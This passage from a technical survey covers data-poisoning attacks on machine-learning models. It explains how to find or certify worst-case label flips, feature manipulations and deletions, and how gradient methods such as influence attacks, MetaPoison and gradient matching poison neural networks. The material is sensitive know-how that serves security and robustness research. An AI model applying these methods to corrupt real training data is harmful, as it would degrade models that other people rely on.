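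A permitted $\delta$ is a global maximum exactly when some number $\mu \ge 0$ satisfies three conditions:

$$(\mu I - K^\top K)\,\delta = K^\top r, \qquad \mu\,(d - \|\delta\|) = 0, \qquad \mu I - K^\top K \succeq 0 .$$

The first two are the KKT conditions, which also hold at local maxima. The third distinguishes global maxima by requiring $\mu$ to be at least $\sigma_1^2$, the square of the largest singular value of $K$.

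To show that these conditions are sufficient, let $g(\delta') = \|K\delta' + r\|^2 + \mu\,(d^2 - \|\delta'\|^2)$. The third condition makes $g$ concave, and the first gives it a zero gradient at $\delta$, so $\delta$ maximises $g$ over all vectors. The second term of $g$ is nonnegative for any permitted $\delta'$, so the damage from $\delta'$ is at most $g(\delta')$, which is at most $g(\delta)$. The second condition makes $g(\delta)$ equal to the damage from $\delta$, so no permitted $\delta'$ does more damage than $\delta$. Jeyakumar and Li (2013) use the same argument for a more general problem in *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints*.

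To apply the test to the ridge example, suppose the prediction is already 0.1 too high and the attacker may change the vector of four labels by a Euclidean distance of up to 2.5. The attacker can then move the prediction by up to 1 in either direction, and $\sigma_1^2 = \|a\|^2 = 0.16$.

| Change to each label | Squared error | $\mu$ | $\mu \ge 0.16$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1.25$ | 1.21 | 0.176 | yes |
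| $-1.25$ | 0.81 | 0.144 | no |

Both attacks satisfy the KKT conditions, and no small permitted change improves either. Only the first also meets the third condition, which proves that no attack can raise the squared error above 1.21.

For any $\mu$ above $\sigma_1^2$, the maximum of $g$ is also an upper bound on the damage. In the example, $\mu = 0.2$ gives a bound of 1.30, and $\mu = 0.176$ gives exactly 1.21. The tightest such bound always equals the true maximum, so there is no duality gap. This follows from the S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1971 and which *Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem* (Wang and Xia, 2014) extends. For this problem, the lemma implies that if no permitted attack does more damage than $D$, a single value of $\mu$ is enough to prove it.

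Liu and colleagues find the maximum with a gradient method that starts in the direction in which damage initially rises fastest. In the ridge example, this start leads to the attack that raises the labels. Their proof requires $K^\top r$ to have a non-zero component along the top singular direction, and they suggest adding a little noise if it doesn't. The algorithm in *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (Hazan and Koren, 2014) also works when that component is zero. It gets within any chosen error of the maximum in time roughly proportional to the number of non-zero entries in the matrix.

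On the regression dataset cadata, Liu and colleagues raised the root-mean-square error from 0.2 to 0.3 with a change of length 3 to a label vector of length about 37. Attackers who used the model's own predictions in place of the true labels did almost as well.

Many realistic additions to the problem break the guarantee. Jeyakumar and Li note that strong duality fails in general when the problem has linear constraints as well as the ball, although they prove that it holds under a condition on the dimensions involved. Limits on individual labels are linear constraints. They do not affect the guarantee for an attacker who minimises cost, but they can break it for one who maximises squared damage. If the only limits are a separate range for each label, the maximum is attained at some corner of the resulting box, which has $2^n$ corners for $n$ labels.

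### Flipped labels

An attacker can only flip a classifier's labels, not shift them by an amount such as 1.25, and the natural budget is the number of flips. The set of attacks within this budget is not convex. The attacker may flip either the first label or the second, but the average of those two attacks is half a flip of each, which is not permitted.

Finding the best label flips remains easy when ridge regression is trained on labels of $-1$ and $+1$ and the attacker wants to lower a single prediction. Flipping label $i$ changes the prediction by $-2a_i y_i$, where $a_i$ is the weight of label $i$ in the prediction, whatever happens to the other labels. The attacker can therefore find the best attack with at most $k$ flips by sorting the labels by $a_i y_i$ and flipping those with the $k$ largest positive values.

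With several predictions, the value of a flip depends on which other labels are flipped. Suppose flipping label 1 moves one prediction by 3.1, while flipping label 2 or label 3 moves another prediction by 3 in the same direction. An attacker who has two flips and greedily maximises the total squared change picks label 1 first and ends with $3.1^2 + 3^2 = 18.61$, but flipping labels 2 and 3 gives $6^2 = 36$. There are about $2 \times 10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 flips from 1,000 labels, and Liu and colleagues describe the problem for label propagation as NP-hard.

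Integer programming can still solve small cases exactly, such as the five flips among 100 points that Sosnin and colleagues certified. It can also give exact certificates against label flips for very wide neural networks. Liu and colleagues assigned each label a probability of being flipped and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. On rcv1, a text dataset, this beat the greedy method at larger budgets. With 1,000 labelled documents, about 30 flips pushed the error rate to around 50%. On images of the digits 1 and 7, two or three flips were enough (the paper gives both figures). Neither gradient descent nor the greedy method comes with a bound, so fewer flips might have sufficed on rcv1.

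## Searching for the global optimum when the attacker chooses features

Label attacks can often be solved exactly because the features stay fixed. In most poisoning attacks, however, the attacker chooses features, which then multiply the model's parameters in the first-order conditions. These products usually make the attacker's problem non-convex, even when the learner's is convex.

Suppose a learner fits $y = \theta x$ to two clean points, $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, -1)$, by ridge regression with a penalty of $\theta^2/2$. The attacker adds one point with the label 1 and may choose its feature $x$ between $-1$ and 0.5. The learner then minimises $2 + \theta^2 + (\theta x - 1)^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

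$$\theta + x^2\theta - x = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{x}{1+x^2} .$$

The loss on the clean points is $2 + \theta^2/2$, so the attacker wants $\theta$ as far from zero as possible. From any starting point above zero, gradient steps take $x$ to 0.5, where $\theta = 0.4$, and stop there. But $x = -1$ gives $\theta = -0.5$, which does more damage. Although the learner's problem is strongly convex for every $x$, the product $x^2\theta$ is an obstacle to finding the global optimum because it makes the set of possible pairs $(x, \theta)$ a nonconvex curve. For example, $(0, 0)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$ are both possible, but their average, $(-0.5, -0.25)$, is not, since $x = -0.5$ gives $\theta = -0.4$.

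Some feature attacks can still be solved exactly. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2021) gives a closed-form solution for an attacker who adds one point of limited size to change one chosen coefficient. For an attacker who also wants to change the other coefficients as little as possible, the paper uses a semidefinite relaxation.

### What is known about hardness

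Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, even when both levels are linear, so no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time. Particular attacks can be much easier. For example, the reward attack on a contextual bandit is a bilevel problem that a quadratic programme solves.

*Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) proves a sharper result for one specific attack, in which the attacker deletes points, or fractions of points, from a linear regression until one chosen coefficient reaches zero. With $n$ points and $d$ features, no algorithm can always decide in time $n^{o(d)}$ whether a given number of deletions is enough, so the exponent has to grow at least in proportion to the number of features. This assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long it takes to solve logical satisfiability problems.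 The result rules out fast exact algorithms but not fast approximations, and it does not cover attackers who add points.

### Branch and bound

General-purpose solvers handle products of unknowns by relaxing them. Take $w = uv$, with $u$ between 0 and 1 and $v$ between $-10$ and 10. The solver treats $w$ as a separate variable and replaces the equation with four linear inequalities, named after Garth McCormick, who published them in 1976:

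$$w \ge -10u, \quad w \ge v + 10u - 10, \quad w \le 10u, \quad w \le v - 10u + 10 .$$

Each inequality comes from multiplying two nonnegative quantities. For example, $u(10 - v) \ge 0$ expands to $w \le 10u$. The true product satisfies all four, so this is a valid relaxation, but other values of $w$ satisfy them too. At $u = 0.5$ and $v = 0$, the product is 0, but the inequalities allow any $w$ from $-5$ to 5.

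The solver reduces this error by splitting the range of a variable and relaxing each part separately. If $u$ lies between 0 and 0.5, the inequalities at the new midpoint, $u = 0.25$ and $v = 0$, allow only values from $-2.5$ to 2.5. In general, the largest error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. Narrow ranges are therefore very important, and the relaxation is useless if a variable has no limits.

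Branch and bound repeats this splitting and discards every part that cannot contain a solution better than the best found so far. A crude bound is enough to show this in the ridge example. If $|x|$ is between $a$ and $b$, then $|\theta|$ is at most $b/(1+a^2)$. Suppose the solver has already found the attack $x = -1$, with $|\theta| = 0.5$.

1. Over the whole range, from $-1$ to 0.5, the bound on $|\theta|$ is 1.
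2. The solver splits the range at 0. Between 0 and 0.5 the bound is 0.5, no better than the known attack, so it discards that part.
3. It splits the rest at $-0.5$. Between $-0.5$ and 0 the bound is again 0.5, and this part goes too. Between $-1$ and $-0.5$ the bound is 0.8.
4. Splitting once more at $-0.75$ leaves two parts with bounds of 0.64 and 0.6.

The largest remaining bound, 0.64, now applies to every permitted attack, so the optimality gap is 0.14. Further splits bring the gap as close to zero as desired, and solvers stop once it is within a small tolerance.

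This takes moments with one variable, but the number of parts can grow exponentially as variables are added. Halving the range of each of 58 parameters just once gives about $3 \times 10^{17}$ parts. The method only works at that size if the relaxations are tight enough for it to discard nearly all the parts early.

### Logistic regression with the sigmoid removed

Costa and colleagues tried to tighten the relaxation for logistic regression. Their attacker adds $q$ points with fixed labels and chooses their features, between 0 and 1, to maximise the loss on the clean training data rather than the minimax surrogate. The learner minimises the sum of the logistic losses plus $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$.

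For a point with label $y = \pm 1$, let $s = -y\,\theta^\top x$, which is positive when the model misclassifies the point. Its loss is $\phi(s) = \log(1+e^s)$, and its pull on the model has strength $\alpha = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the sigmoid of $s$. Writing $i$ for clean points and $k$ for poisoned ones, the learner's zero-gradient condition is

$$2\lambda\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i + \sum_k \alpha_k y_k x_k .$$

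Since the learner's loss is strongly convex, only the trained model satisfies this condition. Adding it as a constraint turns the bilevel problem into an equivalent one-level problem. This problem is nonconvex for three reasons: the attacker maximises a convex function, the sigmoid introduces a nonlinear equation, and the unknown features multiply other unknowns.

The first two disappear with the help of an inequality from convex analysis. For any $s$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

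$$\phi(s) + \phi^*(\alpha) - \alpha s \;\ge\; 0, \qquad \phi^*(\alpha) = \alpha\log\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha),$$

with equality only if $\alpha$ is the sigmoid of $s$. The left-hand side is called the Fenchel gap. At $s = 0$, for instance, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the gap is $0.693 - 0.693 = 0$, but $\alpha = 0.9$ gives a gap of 0.368.

Forcing every gap to be zero would therefore enforce every sigmoid equation. Each gap contains a product $\alpha s$, however, so this alone achieves nothing. Costa and colleagues get rid of the products by adding the gaps together. Taking the inner product of the zero-gradient condition with $\theta$ shows that the products sum to $-2\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. The sum of all the gaps is therefore

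$$\sum_{\text{all points}} \big[\phi(s) + \phi^*(\alpha)\big] + 2\lambda\|\theta\|^2 ,$$

which is convex. They require this sum to be at most zero. No single gap can be negative, so every gap has to be exactly zero, and one convex inequality has replaced all the sigmoid equations. The same substitution rewrites the clean loss as

$$-\sum_i \phi^*(\alpha_i) - \sum_k \big[\phi(s_k) + \phi^*(\alpha_k)\big] - 2\lambda\|\theta\|^2 ,$$

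which is concave, so maximising it is a convex problem.

What remains is the products of features and other unknowns. Costa and colleagues define $h_k = \alpha_k x_k$ and let the solver choose $h_k$ instead of $x_k$. The zero-gradient condition becomes linear, and the limits on the features become $0 \le h_{kj} \le \alpha_k$. At the end, dividing $h_k$ by $\alpha_k$ recovers the poisoned point. The only equations that are still not convex are

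$$\alpha_k s_k = -y_k\,\theta^\top h_k ,$$

one for each poisoned point. With $d$ parameters, each contains $d + 1$ products for McCormick inequalities to relax.

### Limits on the parameters

Those inequalities need finite ranges, and nothing in the original problem limits $\theta$. The regulariser supplies a limit. Let $F(\theta)$ be the total loss on all $N$ points, clean and poisoned, without the regulariser. A model with $\theta = 0$ gives every point a probability of one half, so $F(0) = N\log 2$. At the trained model the gradient of $F$ is $-2\lambda\theta$, and a convex function never goes below its tangents, so

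$$N\log 2 \;\ge\; F(\theta) + 2\lambda\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The losses in $F$ are positive, so $\|\theta\|$ is less than $\sqrt{N\log 2/(2\lambda)}$ whatever the attacker does. Costa and colleagues tighten this bound by solving two small convex problems per parameter to find its smallest and largest possible values.

The inequality also bounds the damage from above without any search, because the clean loss is part of $F$ and so cannot exceed $N\log 2$. This bound reflects only the fact that the learner never does worse on its training data than it would by ignoring the data, so a useful solver has to prove a smaller one.

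### An hour for each attack

Costa and colleagues tested both forms on eight datasets with between 214 and 4,601 records, using 30% of each for training and budgets of 5, 10, 15 and 20%. They ran each form with the basic and the tightened limits, for a total of 128 runs, and gave the open-source solver SCIP one hour per run. SCIP did not prove any attack optimal.

The table gives results at the 5% budget. The losses are totals over the clean training points, and the gaps are percentages of the best attack's loss.

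| Dataset | Best attack found | Upper bound, new form | Upper bound, direct form | Gap, new form | Gap, direct form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 45.55 | 73.8 | 149.0 | 62.0% | 227.1% |
| College | 102.45 | 126.1 | 170.5 | 23.1% | 66.4% |
| OJ | 150.44 | 180.4 | 233.6 | 19.9% | 55.3% |
| Banknote | 210.00 | 248.6 | 300.1 | 18.4% | 42.9% |
| Ionosphere | 52.85 | 62.5 | 76.9 | 18.3% | 45.6% |
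| fgl | 33.37 | 36.4 | 46.4 | 9.0% | 39.2% |
| Spambase | 912.97 | 967.4 | 1,004.4 | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Smarket | 261.98 | 272.9 | 273.1 | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Over all budgets, the new form left gaps of 4.2 to 78.3%, and the direct form left gaps of 4.2 to 227%. Costa and colleagues calculated the direct form's gaps from the bound that needs no search, because SCIP's own bound for this form was worse in every run. On Biopsy, for example, SCIP reached only 661.5 with the tightened limits. The new form beat the search-free bound every time, though only very slightly on Smarket.

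A small percentage gap can mislead because it is relative to the whole loss, not to the damage the attack does. On Smarket, a set of stock-market records, even the clean model is right only 51% of the time. A model that ignores the 375 clean training points has a loss of about 260 on them, and the unpoisoned model's loss can't be higher than that. The best attack reaches 262 and the upper bound is 273, so an attack that does several times as much damage could still exist.

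The most informative result about the method's reach is its failure on fgl, a dataset of glass fragments. At the 5% budget, the attacker adds three points to the existing 64 and the new form has only 33 products, yet an hour was not enough to solve it. By comparison, Spambase has about 4,000 products at the same budget.

The poisoned points are the main reason for the loose bounds. Tightening the limits cut the parameters' ranges to 18–67% of their earlier width, but the strength $\alpha_k$ of a poisoned point could still take almost any value from 0 to 1. On Spambase, $s_k$ could vary over a range about 353 wide, so McCormick inequalities alone allow an error of up to 88 in a single product $\alpha_k s_k$, compared with an entire clean loss of about 900. The tightened limits barely changed the new form's results, as expected, since they mostly narrow the ranges of terms that the new form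 had already made convex.

Finding damaging attacks was far easier than bounding them. Costa and colleagues also ran Ipopt, a local solver, on the direct form from five random starting points. All five runs together took less than a second on average on seven of the eight datasets, and between 8 and 68 seconds on Spambase. The attacks cut test accuracy by up to 0.29, on Banknote with 20% poison, and by 0.26 on Spambase with only 5% poison.

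It is unclear whether the hour-long searches found better attacks than Ipopt. Costa and colleagues averaged Ipopt's results over five random splits of the data but ran SCIP on only one, and they don't report Ipopt's loss for that split. Within the SCIP runs, the direct form with tightened limits always came within about 0.02 of the best loss from any of the four set-ups. This suggests, but does not prove, that the attacks are close to optimal and the bounds are loose. On Biopsy, where 5% poison lowered accuracy by only 0.014, the 62% gap leaves room for a much stronger attack.

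### Linear regression and categories

Squared loss made label attacks easy, but it helps little once features are unknown. A poisoned point contributes $(\theta^\top x - y)\,x$ to the gradient, so each term can multiply three unknowns. *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, 2021; book chapter, 2026) also replaces the learner's problem with its optimality conditions and passes the result to a commercial solver. It optimises either all the poisoned points at once or one batch at a time. The solver finds local optima, so the attacks come without an upper bound.

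Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, extend this to categorical features such as a house's neighbourhood. Each neighbourhood usually gets its own column, with a 1 in the matching column and 0 in the others, so the attacker has to make yes-or-no choices as well as pick numbers. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, found the optimum only for toy problems with one poisoned point and at most two numerical and two categorical features. With three poisoned points it had difficulty improving on its first solutions, and at the size of the usual benchmarks it never got past the initial relaxation.

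Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore used a heuristic instead. It first optimises the numerical features locally. Then, for each poisoned point, it tries the categories that maximise the prediction and those that minimise it, and keeps whichever choice adds more error. On a house-price dataset with 35 numerical and 19 categorical features, this produced a training error 5 to 9% higher than the attack by Şuvak and colleagues did. With weaker regularisation, the increase was 22 to 36%. The earlier attack was therefore well short of optimal on that dataset, and Guedes-Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far short their own is.

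Their paper also contains a mistake that matters for certifying optimality. To give the solver finite ranges, they bound each weight by a multiple of $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\sigma$ is a singular value of the clean data. The theorem uses the largest singular value and its proof uses the smallest, but neither is safe in general, because the expression peaks at $\sigma = \sqrt\lambda$. With two categorical features, for example, each feature's columns add up to the same vector of ones, so the smallest singular value is zero and the proof's version of the bound forces every weight to be zero. A solver given an incorrect bound may exclude the true optimum and then report a worse attack as optimal. Replacing the expression with its peak value, $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, would avoid this. The attacks are unaffected, since retraining the model confirms the damage.

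### Attacks that only delete points

An attacker who can only delete points has no features to choose. Let $w_i$ be 1 if point $i$ stays and 0 if it goes. The zero-gradient condition for linear regression is then

$$\sum_i w_i\,(\theta^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i = 0 .$$

The only products in the condition are between a $w_i$ and a parameter, so the condition is linear in the $w_i$ when the parameters are fixed. With few parameters, the search is therefore much smaller than one would expect from the number of points.

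Most work on this problem comes from people who audit published research rather than people who study attacks. In 2020, Broderick, Giordano and Meager found that removing less than 1% of the data changes the conclusions of several prominent economics studies. Such a conclusion usually rests on the sign of one coefficient, so auditors look for the fewest deletions that reverse the sign. The size of any set that reverses it is only an upper bound on that minimum, but Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, point to published papers that reported the size of a set found by a heuristic as the minimum itself. For a study of incarceration in the American South, the heuristic had to remove at least 19% of the data, but Freund and Hopkins found a set of less than 6%.

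In the simplest case, the regression compares a treated group with an untreated one, and the coefficient is the difference between their averages. To shrink it with a given number of deletions, the best attack removes the highest treated outcomes and the lowest untreated ones. After sorting the outcomes, the attacker only has to try each way of splitting the deletions between the groups. Suppose the treated outcomes are 5, 3 and 1 and the untreated ones are 2, 1 and 0, so the difference is 2. One deletion can reduce it to 1 at best, while deleting 5 and 3 reduces it to zero, so the minimum needed to reach zero is two. Freund and Hopkins prove that this method is exact and apply it to seven trials of small loans in developing countries, most with thousands or tens of thousands of records.

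For regressions with a few more features, Moitra and Rohatgi divide the space of possible parameters into regions. Within a region, every prediction error keeps its sign and roughly its size, so a linear programme approximates the problem well. They tested a practical version on house prices in 506 districts of Boston, with one regression for each of the 156 ordered pairs of features. In 116 regressions, the upper and lower bounds on how many districts must be deleted to cancel an effect were within a factor of two. In one regression, a greedy search needed to delete 90% of the districts, while their algorithm needed only 27% and proved that at least 8% was necessary. The effect came entirely from the 27% of districts with any land zoned for large lots, and the greedy search missed their joint influence because it deleted them one by one.

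Freund and Hopkins gave the same 156 regressions to Gurobi, which uses branch and bound with McCormick inequalities. They let the $w_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, so the optimum is a lower bound for the problem in which each sample is either kept or deleted whole. Gurobi closed the optimality gap to below 1% on 94% of the regressions, usually in less than ten seconds on a laptop. Branch and bound failed to do this for logistic regression, but these problems have two parameters instead of dozens, and their products are far simpler. On one of the loan studies, however, Gurobi reported a wrong answer as optimal until Freund and Hopkins added another constraint.

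This success ends quickly as the number of dimensions increases. On 1,000 synthetic points with four features and a strong trend, Gurobi could not prove that reversing the trend requires deleting even one point. An eigenvalue-based algorithm proved that it requires deleting at least 10% of the data. On real studies with dozens or hundreds of parameters, neither method gave a useful lower bound.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, made much more progress by abandoning general-purpose search. Their algorithm splits the effect of deleting points into a first-order part, which is additive across points, and higher-order parts, which it bounds. A second version handles categorical features, which are difficult because deleting every member of a category makes the regression singular. The bounds hold for any dataset, and the paper proves that they nearly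 match each other when the data comes from a sufficiently well-behaved distribution.

They audited 14 regressions from three economics papers. One regression, from a paper on whether dictatorships overstate their economic growth, has 3,895 records and 209 parameters. Gurobi had given no lower bound for it. Within 25 seconds, the new algorithm proved that reversing the result requires at least 29 deletions, and the smallest known set that does so has 110. In another regression, from a study of cash transfers with 4,543 records and 18 parameters, the lower bound and the size of the smallest known set are both 5, so that deletion attack is provably optimal on real data of realistic size. For the other 12 regressions, the smallest known set is between 1.2 and 3.8 times the lower bound.

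These bounds also cover some attackers who add points. Suppose someone inserted fewer than 29 records into the growth study. Deleting those records would restore the clean data, and no deletion that small can reverse the result, so the clean data must lead to the same conclusion. Unlike the minimax bounds, this argument doesn't require clean data. It applies only to the sign of one coefficient in a linear regression, and an attacker who inserted more records than the bound allows may have reversed the result.

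## Why gradient-based attacks on neural networks carry no certificate

Within an hour, branch and bound could not certify an attack on logistic regression with three poisoned points. Neural networks have millions of parameters, so researchers who attack them use gradients instead of global search. They compute the hypergradient, which is the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to the poisoned data, taken through the training process. They then move each poisoned point in the most damaging direction and repeat.

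Gradient-based attacks on neural networks can do a lot of damage, but proving one optimal is difficult for four reasons. The attacker's problem has local optima. Many different models may fit the same training data equally well. Real training stops early and depends on a random seed. Finally, following a gradient gives no upper bound on the damage other attacks could do. The local optima and the missing bound affect gradient attacks even on convex learners.

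### Differentiating through training

Let $x$ be the features of a poisoned point and $\hat\theta(x)$ the model that minimises the training loss $L(\theta, x)$. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta(x),\, x) = 0 .$$

This holds for every $x$, so the left-hand side stays at zero as $x$ changes. Differentiating it with the chain rule gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dx} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},$$

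where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to $\theta$. The attacker's objective $J$ depends on $x$ only through the trained model, so the hypergradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{dx} = -\nabla J(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} .$$

The last factor measures how moving the point changes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the model's parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that change into a shift of the minimum, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The first factor converts the shift into a change in the attacker's objective.

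In the ridge regression with one poisoned point, the learner minimises $2 + \theta^2 + (\theta x - 1)^2$ and the clean loss is $2 + \theta^2/2$. At $x = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.4$, the Hessian is 2.5 and the mixed derivative is $-1.2$, so $\theta$ rises by 0.48 per unit of $x$. The clean loss rises by 0.4 per unit of $\theta$, so the hypergradient is $0.4 \times 0.48 = 0.192$. Because the hypergradient is positive, gradient ascent keeps the point at its upper limit of 0.5. The hypergradient is zero at $x = -1$, the best attack, but also at $x = 0$, where the attack does no damage.

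The derivation depends on four conditions:

- The training loss has continuous second derivatives.
- The learner reaches an exact minimum. Otherwise the gradient is not zero and the first equation is false.
- The Hessian at the minimum is invertible, so the loss curves upward in every direction.
- The minimum is unique. The formula tracks one minimum as the data changes and gives no warning of a jump to another.

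*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) points out that neural network training rarely reaches an exact minimum, so researchers usually evaluate the formula at whatever parameters training has reached.

Regularised logistic regression meets all four conditions, but an SVM does not, because the hinge loss has a corner and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. Koh and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation of the hinge loss to compute hypergradients.

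### What each approximation leaves out

ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries and is too large to invert in practice. Attackers instead use approximations that take less computation, each with its own error.

The influence attack of Koh and colleagues is named after influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a small change to one data point changes a fitted model. The attack solves $Hv = \nabla J$ iteratively, without ever writing down the Hessian $H$. Each step needs only the product of $H$ with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. For a convex learner, more steps make the answer as accurate as the attacker likes. A neural network's Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, and Liao and colleagues note that these iterative solvers are then not guaranteed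 to converge.

A common shortcut is to write the inverse Hessian as a series, $H^{-1} = \sum_{k \ge 0} (I - H)^k$, and keep only the first few terms. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. The exact inverse multiplies the flatter direction by 100. Ten terms of the series multiply it by only 9.6, and a single term, which ignores curvature, multiplies it by 1. The steeper direction is scaled correctly in every case, so the approximate hypergradient has the wrong direction as well as the wrong length. It underweights the flat directions, where data moves the model most easily.

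Liao and colleagues propose a method that keeps more of the curvature by using KFAC, which approximates each layer's curvature separately with two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, KFAC stores two million numbers instead of a trillion. On models up to the size of the language model BERT, it gave a better trade-off between speed and results than truncated series or iterative solvers. But it ignores interactions between layers, and even a more accurate hypergradient gives only a local direction.

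Another approach, unrolled training, avoids the inverse by simulating a few steps of training and differentiating through them. If the simulation starts at a minimum and uses a step size of 1, unrolling $K$ steps gives exactly the same answer as keeping $K$ terms of the series, so it neglects the same flat directions. Longer simulations are more accurate but require more computation. MetaPoison, an attack from 2020, unrolls only two steps but averages over 24 networks. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Witches' Brew* that MetaPoison requires about 8,900 passes through the training data.

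*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* uses the full formula but applies it before training has finished. In its method, total gradient descent ascent, the attacker takes one step along the hypergradient, the learner takes 20 ordinary training steps, and the two keep alternating. Because the learner is not at a minimum when the attacker moves, the formula gives only an approximate derivative, and the error depends on how far training still has to go. The attacker also trains a second network that converts clean images into poisoned ones. This network can produce tens of thousands of images at once, but the attack can use only images that the network can produce.

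Gradient matching leaves out the learner's response altogether. To make a network give one chosen image a wrong label, Geiping and colleagues take a network trained on clean data, hold it fixed, and slightly alter a small share of the training images. They try to make the altered images' combined training gradient point in the same direction as the gradient that would train the network to give the wrong label. This requires only one network and no inverse Hessian. Poisoning ImageNet, which has over a million images, took less than four GPU hours, compared with an estimated 500 GPU days for MetaPoison. The method is inexact because it aligns the two gradients at one set of parameters, while a newly trained network passes through many others.

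### Local optima on convex learners

All these methods follow a gradient from a starting point, and even an exact hypergradient can lead to a poor local optimum. This happens to the influence attack on SVMs, even though training an SVM is a convex problem. With 3% poison on the Enron dataset, the influence attack reached a test error of 18.3%, while the KKT attack, which solves for points that produce a chosen decoy model, reached 22.5% under the same conditions.

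The difference was much larger on MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, where the influence attack raised test error by 7.5 percentage points and the earlier attack based on semidefinite programming had raised it by 39. Koh and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the step size or starting points badly, or that gradient methods may be weak at such large budgets. Without the earlier result, they would have had no sign that the influence attack was so far from optimal.

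Details unrelated to the hypergradient formula also matter a lot. A basic version of the influence attack never got past 10% test error on Enron. The improved version reached 21% by smoothing the hinge loss, placing the poisoned points at only two locations, and rounding word counts more carefully.

Total gradient descent ascent shows the same weakness on another convex learner. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports that 3% poison designed for logistic regression cut its accuracy on MNIST by 2.79 points, while poison designed for a convolutional network cut it by 3.22. An optimal attack on logistic regression would have done at least as much damage as one designed for a different model. More computation did not reliably help. Taking twenty attacker steps for every learner step raised the damage to 3.06 points, but taking twenty steps of each lowered it to 2.57.

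### One training set, many models

When the training loss has more than one minimiser, the damage from an attack is ambiguous, and a better search cannot fix this. For example, suppose a linear model predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ and is trained with squared loss on a single point, $x = (1, 0)$ with the label 1. The training loss is $(\theta_1 - 1)^2$, so every model with $\theta_1 = 1$ fits perfectly, whatever the value of $\theta_2$.

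On the test input $(0, 1)$, whose correct label is 0, the model predicts $\theta_2$, so its loss is $\theta_2^2$. The training loss does not depend on $\theta_2$, so gradient descent leaves $\theta_2$ at its initial value. The test loss is 0 if training starts at $\theta_2 = 0$ and 9 if it starts at $\theta_2 = 3$. Both models minimise the training loss exactly on the same dataset, so the damage this dataset does is undefined without a specified training procedure.

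The hypergradient is undefined too, because the Hessian is zero in the direction of $\theta_2$ and has no inverse.

Large neural networks are usually in this position because they have enough parameters to fit their training data in many ways. Some differences between these fits are harmless, such as swapping two hidden units, which changes the parameters but not the predictions. Other fits give the same predictions on the training data but different predictions on new inputs, as the two models in the example do.

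Solla and Royset note that the outer objective of a bilevel problem can take several values at once, or jump, when the inner problem is convex but not strongly convex. They adopt the optimistic convention, which resolves ties among inner solutions in favour of whoever solves the outer problem, here the attacker. In the two-parameter example, this convention makes the attacker's damage infinite, because $\theta_2$ can be arbitrarily large, while resolving ties in the learner's favour makes the damage zero. Neither convention describes a learner that runs gradient descent from a particular starting point.

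To see a jump, let an attacker add one training point, $(0, x)$ with the label 1, where $x$ is between 0 and 1. The learner now minimises

$$(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + (x\theta_2 - 1)^2 .$$

For any $x$ above zero, the minimum is unique, with $\theta_2 = 1/x$, and the test loss is $1/x^2$. This loss is 4 at $x = 0.5$ and 100 at $x = 0.1$, and it grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero. At $x = 0$, the added point has no effect on training, and a learner that starts at zero has a test loss of zero. No attack is optimal, because reducing any positive $x$ to a smaller positive value increases the loss.

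A regulariser would make the minimum unique, but that only helps if training reaches it. Suppose the learner uses only the original point, starts at $\theta_2 = 3$, and adds a penalty of $0.0005\,\|\theta\|^2$. The unique minimum has $\theta_2 = 0$. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1, $\theta_2$ is still 2.71 and the test loss is 7.4.

### When training stops, and where it starts

A limit on training time also changes which attack is best. When $x$ is small, the training loss is nearly flat in $\theta_2$, so gradient descent moves slowly. The table shows the test loss for two choices of the added point when training starts at zero, takes steps of size 0.1 and uses no regulariser.

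| Added point | After 1,000 steps | After 4,000 steps | At the exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.08$ | 81 | 154 | 156 |
| $x = 0.04$ | 47 | 326 | 625 |

The best attack is close to $x = 0.08$ against a learner that stops after 1,000 steps, and close to $x = 0.04$ against one that stops after 4,000. An attacker who assumes exact training would choose an even smaller $x$ and do less damage in either case.

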